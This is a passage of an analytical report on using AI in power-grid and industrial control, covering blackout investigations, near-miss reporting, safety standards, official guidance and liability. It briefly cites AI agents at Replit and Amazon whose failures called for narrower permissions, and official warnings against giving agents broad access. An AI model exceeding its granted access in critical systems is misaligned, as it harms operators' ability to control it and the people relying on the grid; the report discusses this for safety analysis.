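| AWS outage | No | None before the deletion | A second check of the plan's age |
| Stalled robotaxis | Yes | Hours | Cars that needed less help, or more staff |
| Replit and Amazon agents | Yes | Unclear | Narrower permissions |

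The Iberian blackout is the strongest argument for faster control. Voltage climbed for 57 seconds before the transformer near Granada tripped, and automatic switching could have connected more shunt reactors in that time. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that Spain made little use of such switching. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. These measures don't require machine intelligence, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the recommended solutions as ready to deploy. A language model that took 20 seconds to answer could have answered twice before the transformer tripped, but barely once between the trip and the loss of synchronism.

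A slower but more capable advisory program might have been useful earlier, during the swings. Operators followed an agreed procedure that reduced the swings but also raised the voltage. By simulating the procedure first, the program could have recommended connecting reactors at the same time, provided its model included the rooftop systems and the incorrect protection settings that the operators did not know about.

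The 2003 blackout is the best example of a failure in which a more capable program could have helped. Around 3 p.m. MISO's software listed several hundred possible violations, more than people could easily sort through. A program could have matched each open breaker to its line, ranked the dangers and detected that AEP's phone calls contradicted FirstEnergy's screens, which showed no alarms. It would have had to run on separate computers, or it might have stopped when FirstEnergy's servers failed.

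More capable driving software would have kept more of Waymo's cars moving, and the company's repair makes the software more capable. It also makes the whole fleet newly dependent on Waymo's reports of regional power cuts. If Waymo reported a cut by mistake, or failed to report a real one, every car would have the same wrong information.

More speed would have been useless or harmful in the 737 MAX crashes, the Flash Crash and the AWS outage, and the repairs were simple checks. The blackout in Spain gives little support to Venayagamoorthy's claim that modern grids need thinking machines, because the missing equipment was conventional. However, all these judgements are made with hindsight, when investigators can see which check would have stopped a particular accident but not what new accidents a more complicated controller would have caused.

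### The failures that nobody counts

Investigators study accidents, but hardly anyone counts the accidents that people or software prevented. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous software errors and correct 990 of them. The other ten lead to accidents, and each official report describes an operator who failed. Someone who reads only those ten reports might conclude that operators are useless, although they corrected 99 per cent of the errors. Accident reports would be just as misleading about a program that had prevented 990 out of 1,000 accidents.

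Accident reports are also unreliable for judging how dangerous a particular practice is. Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output on the day of the blackout, but they had done so on ordinary days too, so the blackout by itself is weak evidence that the practice is dangerous. The evidence against it comes from the physics and from the panel's simulations of what would have happened with better voltage control.

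The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had a near miss on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. MCAS, acting on data from the same faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including the use of the cut-off switches, and that nobody investigated the flight as a serious incident before the aircraft took off again. The next crew did not receive the warning about MCAS that this flight could have provided.

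Reporting thresholds exclude other near misses. ENTSO-E's rules require an expert panel only for incidents in the two most serious classes. According to a passage from the panel's report, reproduced by the blog gruizlegal (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, but an excess counts as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier swings did not count as violations either. If the generators had stayed connected and the voltage had come back down, the danger might not have appeared in the official statistics at all.

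Companies apply their own thresholds for reporting failures. AWS commits to a public report only when an issue affects customers broadly and significantly. Waymo would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company gave the state regulator no count of stalled cars. Without the number of remote workers per car, outsiders cannot calculate how large a power cut the fleet could now handle.

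OpenAI's 19 cases have the same problem, but it is more severe. If its agents had carried out a million comparable tasks, the failure rate would be about one in 53,000. If they had carried out 100 million, it would be about one in 5 million. Both figures assume that OpenAI found and published every case. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will also appear to have worse agents than one that does neither.

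Even a full investigation depends on the data investigators can get. In Spain, 208 megawatts of small wind and solar units either cut their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine. The panel wants permanent rules for sharing data, so that legal negotiations do not delay the next investigation. Investigators also have few major blackouts to compare. UKERC puts the worldwide average at one or two large power-system failures a year, on grids that differ in equipment, weather and rules.

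Smaller events are much more common than major failures. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators examine every unexpected generator trip during normal operation to find wrong settings before they contribute to a blackout. The equivalent for a control room with AI would be to record every recommendation that an operator rejected and every command that a safety gate blocked, along with the total numbers of recommendations and commands. FirstEnergy had some evidence of this kind before August 2003. Its alarm software had already failed several times, and the company had decided to replace it.

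## What operators use and what regulators allow

In September 2026 New York's regulators ordered the state's utilities to list the AI programs they run, which a utility must do before it can count how often its operators reject those programs' advice. Power companies have so far described using AI mostly for forecasting, inspection and planning. Fewer have AI software that advises a control room, and machine-learning programs that control equipment without approval do only narrow jobs. Safety standards and official guidance favour this arrangement, although few of the binding rules for grids mention AI.

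### New York's inventory

The order of 17 September gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must also disclose their AI policies, which New York's Public Service Commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports will be due twice a year and must state whether a system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls this an audit, but the utilities are describing their own systems and could easily leave out AI that a supplier has built into a device without publicising it.

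Utilities have made some of their uses of AI public. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find faulty equipment before it affects customers. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid capacity for large new customers. Other programs predict outages and electricity use. None of these uses involves opening a breaker or setting a generator's output.

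The commission defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. Read literally, this includes statistical demand forecasts of a kind that utilities have used for decades, so a company with a long inventory may not have adopted much new technology. The regulators' worries include invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and brittleness, but these risks differ between systems. A demand forecast cannot invent a maintenance record, for example, but it can fail in weather unlike any in its training data. To judge how far AI controls equipment, the regulators would need to know whether a person approves each action and what happens if the program stops.

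### From forecasts to closed-loop control

The frequencies in this table are estimates from utilities' statements, trade reporting and official documents, not a census.

| Use | Typical job | How common | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predict demand, weather or outages | Routine at many utilities | Schedulers and scheduling software |
| Maintenance | Find failing equipment or overgrown trees | Routine at many utilities | Repair and inspection crews |
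| Planning | Study new connections and spare capacity | A growing number of projects | Planning engineers |
| Control-room advice | Warn of trouble or suggest remedies | A few systems, many still in development | Operators |
| Closed-loop control | Adjust a process or a fleet of devices | Established only in narrow jobs | The equipment itself |

Forecasting is the most mature use. Utility Dive reports that power companies already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI forecasts, and Britain's grid operator has used solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that applies machine learning to satellite images. If a grid expects demand of 30,000 megawatts, cutting the typical forecast error from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent reduces it from 600 megawatts to 450, so the operator may be able to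 keep fewer power stations in reserve.

A forecast can influence equipment without issuing commands. If scheduling software reads the forecast automatically, it affects which power stations run without anyone approving it first. The label "advisory" therefore fits only if someone looks at the forecast and could change it.

Maintenance programs give engineers more time to check an answer, but they raise many false alarms because failures are rare. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 transformers will fail next month. A program that detects 4 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the healthy ones raises about 24 alarms, 20 of them false. That may still be useful, since crews can inspect 24 transformers far more easily than 1,000.

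**Planning** has attracted much of the recent investment because data centres want connections faster than utilities can study them. Portland General Electric in Oregon has invested in AI to speed up this process. In *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs* (Santamaria, 2026), the head of Amazon Web Services' energy business claims that the first utilities to use AI for planning get faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. His company sells the computing that these tools need, and early adopters may also be better run in other ways.

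**Tools that advise control rooms** are still much closer to development than to routine use. In Europe, GridOptions offers operators plans for preventing overloads. In the United States, the Department of Energy is funding more such tools through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The programme's grid projects cover operations, connection studies and real-time support for operators, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The government wants these tools to exist, but operators may or may not adopt them.

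**Closed-loop control** by learned programs dates back to at least the 1990s, when Georgia Power's Hammond coal station used GNOCIS, a program with neural networks that could either recommend combustion settings to operators or change them directly. It worked within limits, on top of the station's ordinary controls. Today some local controllers run small pre-trained models, and software directs the batteries in virtual power plants. Each of these programs adjusts one process or one fleet, a much narrower task than running a transmission grid.

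Surveys of executives provide little evidence of what operators use. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that 94 per cent of utility executives expect AI to contribute significantly to revenue growth within three years. IBM sells AI to utilities, and the question measures executives' hopes rather than their companies' current use of AI.

In September 2025, China's energy authorities called for at least five specialised large models to be in wide use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. State Grid, the larger of the country's two main grid companies, had announced its own model, Guangming, in December 2024. It is unclear from these announcements how often dispatchers follow the model's advice, or whether any model can operate equipment. In Europe, participants in a report developed with the industry association Eurelectric and the Italian grid operator Terna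 said adoption would depend on trusted data, secure deployment, validation, a prepared workforce and the confidence of regulators, according to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative.

### Reconstructing what a program did

Poor records are one reason utilities hesitate to expand their use of AI. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but Wilden also reports that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, limit wider use.

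Suppose that at 2:10 p.m. an AI adviser recommends opening a line, the dispatcher agrees, and another line overloads. To find the cause, investigators need the state estimate from 2:10, the exact version of the model, any documents it retrieved, the results of the tools it called, and the screen the dispatcher saw. With only the final recommendation, they cannot tell whether the error came from the program's reasoning or its data, so they don't know whether to change the program or improve the sensors.

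A language model's own explanation cannot replace this record, because it may be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer. If the model ran on a cloud service and the supplier has replaced it since the event, investigators cannot run the old one again unless somebody kept it.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have to show in advance that equipment for preventing accidents will work, even if it has a good record. The main international standard for doing so is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with stricter targets at each higher level. The targets also depend on whether the equipment operates only in an emergency or continuously.

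| Level | Equipment that acts in rare emergencies must fail in fewer than | Equipment that works continuously must fail dangerously less often than | Successful emergency tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 emergencies | 10⁻⁵ per hour | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | About 30,000 |

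The last column is not part of the standard. It applies the same arithmetic as for failure-free operating hours.

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) based on the risk. Suppose a turbine would overspeed dangerously once every 10 years, and its owner will tolerate an accident once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most 1 of every 500 emergencies, so it must meet SIL 2.

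Passing the 300 tests implied by the table would not be enough to qualify a learned shutdown program for SIL 2, because IEC 61508 does not accept software on test results alone. The targets work best for hardware that wears out at random, whereas software fails whenever a situation triggers one of its faults. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers should specify, design, review, test and modify software, with stricter methods at higher levels.

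Learned components fit these methods badly for several reasons.

- In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "close the valve above 90 bar" to particular lines of code. A neural network spreads its behaviour over thousands or billions of parameters.
- The training data partly define what the program does, so missing data can act like a missing requirement. A reviewer who reads the code will not find the omission.
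- Testers can exercise every line of a network's code with a single input, because the same arithmetic runs each time. Complete code coverage therefore reveals very little about its behaviour.
- Retraining can change the response to any input. Engineers have to reassess the whole component, whereas a small change to ordinary code may affect only one function.

The 2010 edition of the standard lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A designer who uses a method with that label has to justify the choice.

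ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers a way to sort the cases instead of treating all AI alike. It considers both where the AI sits and how well engineers understand the technology. The positions, with examples from power systems, are roughly these:

- **Inside the safety function.** A neural network decides whether to shut down a turbine.
- **In its development.** A program proposes relay settings, which engineers check and install.
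- **Outside it, but able to affect it.** A learned controller runs the turbine, and its mistakes make the shutdown system act more often.
- **Separated from it.** A program forecasts maintenance costs and has no connection to the turbine.

The report divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, which might include a small decision tree that an engineer can read in full. Class II needs additional methods, such as testing the training data and monitoring the system in operation. No known set of methods is adequate for Class III. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against this one. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, along with guidance and worked examples.

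This approach favors the design that engineers already use in runtime assurance. If a conventional shutdown system can stop the turbine whatever the learned controller does, most of the required proof concerns the shutdown system. The controller still matters. If it caused an emergency every week, a safeguard that fails once in 500 emergencies would let through an accident about every ten years.

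### Official guidance on AI and physical equipment

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners of operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment, and places AI uses in a standard hierarchy that runs from sensors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 to detect unusual readings, predict failures and support operators. They typically use language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from their equipment.

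The agencies take their firmest position on safety. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it can invent plausible but false information. For other uses they advise companies to:

1. Check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.
2. Test on separate equipment before connecting the AI to the working plant.
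3. Send data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in.
4. Limit AI's active control of equipment where no person is in the loop.
5. Set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.
6. Log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, distinct from those of staff and other machines.

The agencies warn, as Wiener did in 1960, that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice. Human approval therefore suits slow decisions, while fast ones depend on automatic fallback.

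The sixth item would supply part of the evidence that Wilden's expert found missing. It does not specify how long to keep the logs, or whether a supplier must keep old versions of its model.

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional program that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner wants to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk given in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. Staff could also postpone an inspection because the program wrongly predicted no failure, and for a large generator that mistake could be more expensive.

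The advice also covers suppliers, some of whom now sell devices containing AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies want owners to ask where the model runs, whether it can work without the supplier's cloud, and how to switch it off. They want suppliers to tell customers about any signs that a model can give improper advice. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements.

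### Guidance on agents

Five months later, six agencies from the same group of countries issued separate advice on language-model agents. Their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, and suggests that a company first consider simplifying or eliminating the task. The agencies also warned against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. In August 2026, in response to an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on low-risk tasks and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

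It is less clear how this applies to a control room. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the notice from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, describes its subject as agents in information technology, meaning office computing. The December principles include agents, but most of their detail concerns predictive models and AI in general. An operator who wants an agent to propose switching actions therefore has to combine the two documents. Together they point to a cautious design, with read-only access to grid data, a separate safety gate and approval by a person. Neither document covers how to test the gate against false measurements, the main weakness in Xia's experiment.

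### Binding rules for grids and reactors

NERC's mandatory standards in North America regulate tasks and people more than particular kinds of software. Companies must staff real-time control positions with certified operators. Transmission operators must also ensure that a person or a system assesses the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. An AI program could help with the assessment, but the company would remain responsible for it.

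The test that matters more for AI is in the cybersecurity standards, which broadly cover computers whose failure or misuse would harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. They clearly cover a program that sends commands to power stations every few seconds, but normally not one that forecasts tomorrow's demand. The test suits equipment failures, where urgency and danger often go together, but works less well for a shared forecasting service. If twenty companies use the same service and it underestimates demand on a cold morning, they may all start too few power stations, hours before anyone sees a problem.

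The standards were also developed for computers in a company's own buildings, so it is hard to show that a control system in a supplier's cloud complies. NERC has been working on rules for such services. Until companies have a clear way to comply, the standards discourage them from putting urgent functions in the cloud, though they can move slower functions there with much less scrutiny.

Nuclear regulators start from a stricter position. US rules have traditionally required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for AI describes five levels: no AI, AI that offers insight, AI that collaborates with people, AI that operates under human supervision, and full autonomy. These levels help the commission decide how closely to examine a proposal, but a level's inclusion in the plan does not mean the commission has approved its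 use.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in which they tie the amount of scrutiny to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A program that searches maintenance documents needs much less evidence than one that moves control rods. The British approach leaves more of the method to the plant's owner, who must demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. An owner could in theory make that case for a learned controller, but testing can seldom provide the necessary evidence about rare failures, so the practical route is again to keep the reactor safe when the AI fails.

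### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes as "high-risk" any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

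Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, so a controller that a utility installs in 2027 could run for 15 years without having to comply.

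The Act's definition of a safety component is open to interpretation. Its introductory text describes a component that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as a program that monitors water pressure. On this reading, a learned program that shuts down an overheating transformer is high-risk, while a program that decides the output of every power station might not be, because the grid needs it to run. But another part of the Act also includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, which could make the second program high-risk too. An ordinary demand forecast is probably not a safety component under either definition.

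Makers of high-risk systems for infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. They must report serious incidents, with a deadline as short as two days for infrastructure. But a disruption must be "serious and irreversible" to meet the relevant definition, so a blackout that ends the next morning may not count unless it also injures someone or causes serious damage.

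### Too many rules or too few

Some technology suppliers think regulators already keep out too much, and they complain of a years-long pattern of rejection, according to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*. One of them, Kim Getgen, whose organisation connects new suppliers with the industry, said that "the system bias exists". The delay may leave transmission capacity unused. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that better sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts on existing lines, although this is a potential gain, not a measured one.

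But the complaint is mainly about money. E&E News identifies rising electricity prices as the obstacle, since regulators must decide whether customers should pay for a new tool. US utilities can also usually profit from investing in a substation, but may recover only the cost of a software subscription. Weaker safety rules would not change either incentive, but better evidence might, such as results from a trial that alternates the old and new methods, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling plants.

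Utility staff give their own reasons for moving slowly. Panellists at an industry session, including an inspection manager from Dominion Energy, said employees would rely on AI only if it fitted their existing work, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. Siemens Energy sells control systems, so this is also a sales argument, but it matches the government agencies' advice.

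Other critics worry about what the rules leave out, especially agents and dependence on the cloud. Two sets of official guidance now address agents, so the critics are partly wrong about them, but the guidance is voluntary and companies with the weakest controls have the least reason to follow it. The concern about the cloud is stronger because most rules apply to one system in one company, while a flaw in a shared model or data centre could affect many companies that each comply. Regulators could find some of these shared dependencies by comparing suppliers across utilities in New York's inventories, since ten companies might list ten different planning tools that all call the same language model.

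Both sides can be right because they are concerned with different software. A utility may struggle to get approval for a tool that rates the capacity of its lines while coming to rely on a cloud forecast that no safety regulator has examined, and extra paperwork for the tool would not make the forecast safer.

### Who is answerable

CISA and its partners write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". That rules out blaming the program but does not specify which humans are responsible. If a dispatcher in North America follows an AI recommendation and causes a blackout, NERC's standards hold the power company responsible, even if the advice came from a supplier. The company may be able to recover money from the supplier, depending on their contract. The dispatcher could face discipline, but the company chose the software, the training and the time available for checking.

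The EU's AI Act divides duties between the maker of a high-risk system and the company that uses it. The maker must design the system so that an overseer can disregard its output or stop it, and must take account of people's tendency to trust automation too much. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the maker's duties, and it might do so by retraining a purchased model on local data. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence, but a utility cannot use these rules to recover its own business losses.

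In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that the organisation that must explain an automated decision in the EU often does not hold the evidence it needs to do so. His examples come from hiring, lending and customer service, but a utility that takes recommendations from a cloud-based program has the same problem. The utility knows what its dispatcher did, but the supplier may hold the only record of why the program recommended that action. The utility can secure access to that record in its contract before it installs the system, when it has far more bargaining power than it would after a blackout.

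Ignoring a recommendation can also create liability. In the transformer example, 24 alarms include 4 real faults. If the company ignores an alarm and the transformer explodes, the ignored warning will look damning, even though five out of six such warnings are false. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on the costs. A 1 in 6 chance of a €1 million failure is an expected loss of about €167,000, so refusing a €5,000 inspection would be hard to defend. If an inspection found nothing wrong, the company could easily defend a decision not to replace the transformer immediately for €2 million. A company can protect its staff by deciding beforehand what they must do for each kind of alarm.

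Blame is least fair when it falls on a dispatcher who formally approves actions without enough time to check them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. If a recommendation takes four minutes to verify and the dispatcher has 90 seconds, the approval is weak evidence of the dispatcher's judgment. The managers who set up the procedure knew the deadline and could have required an earlier warning, an automatic check or a safe default.
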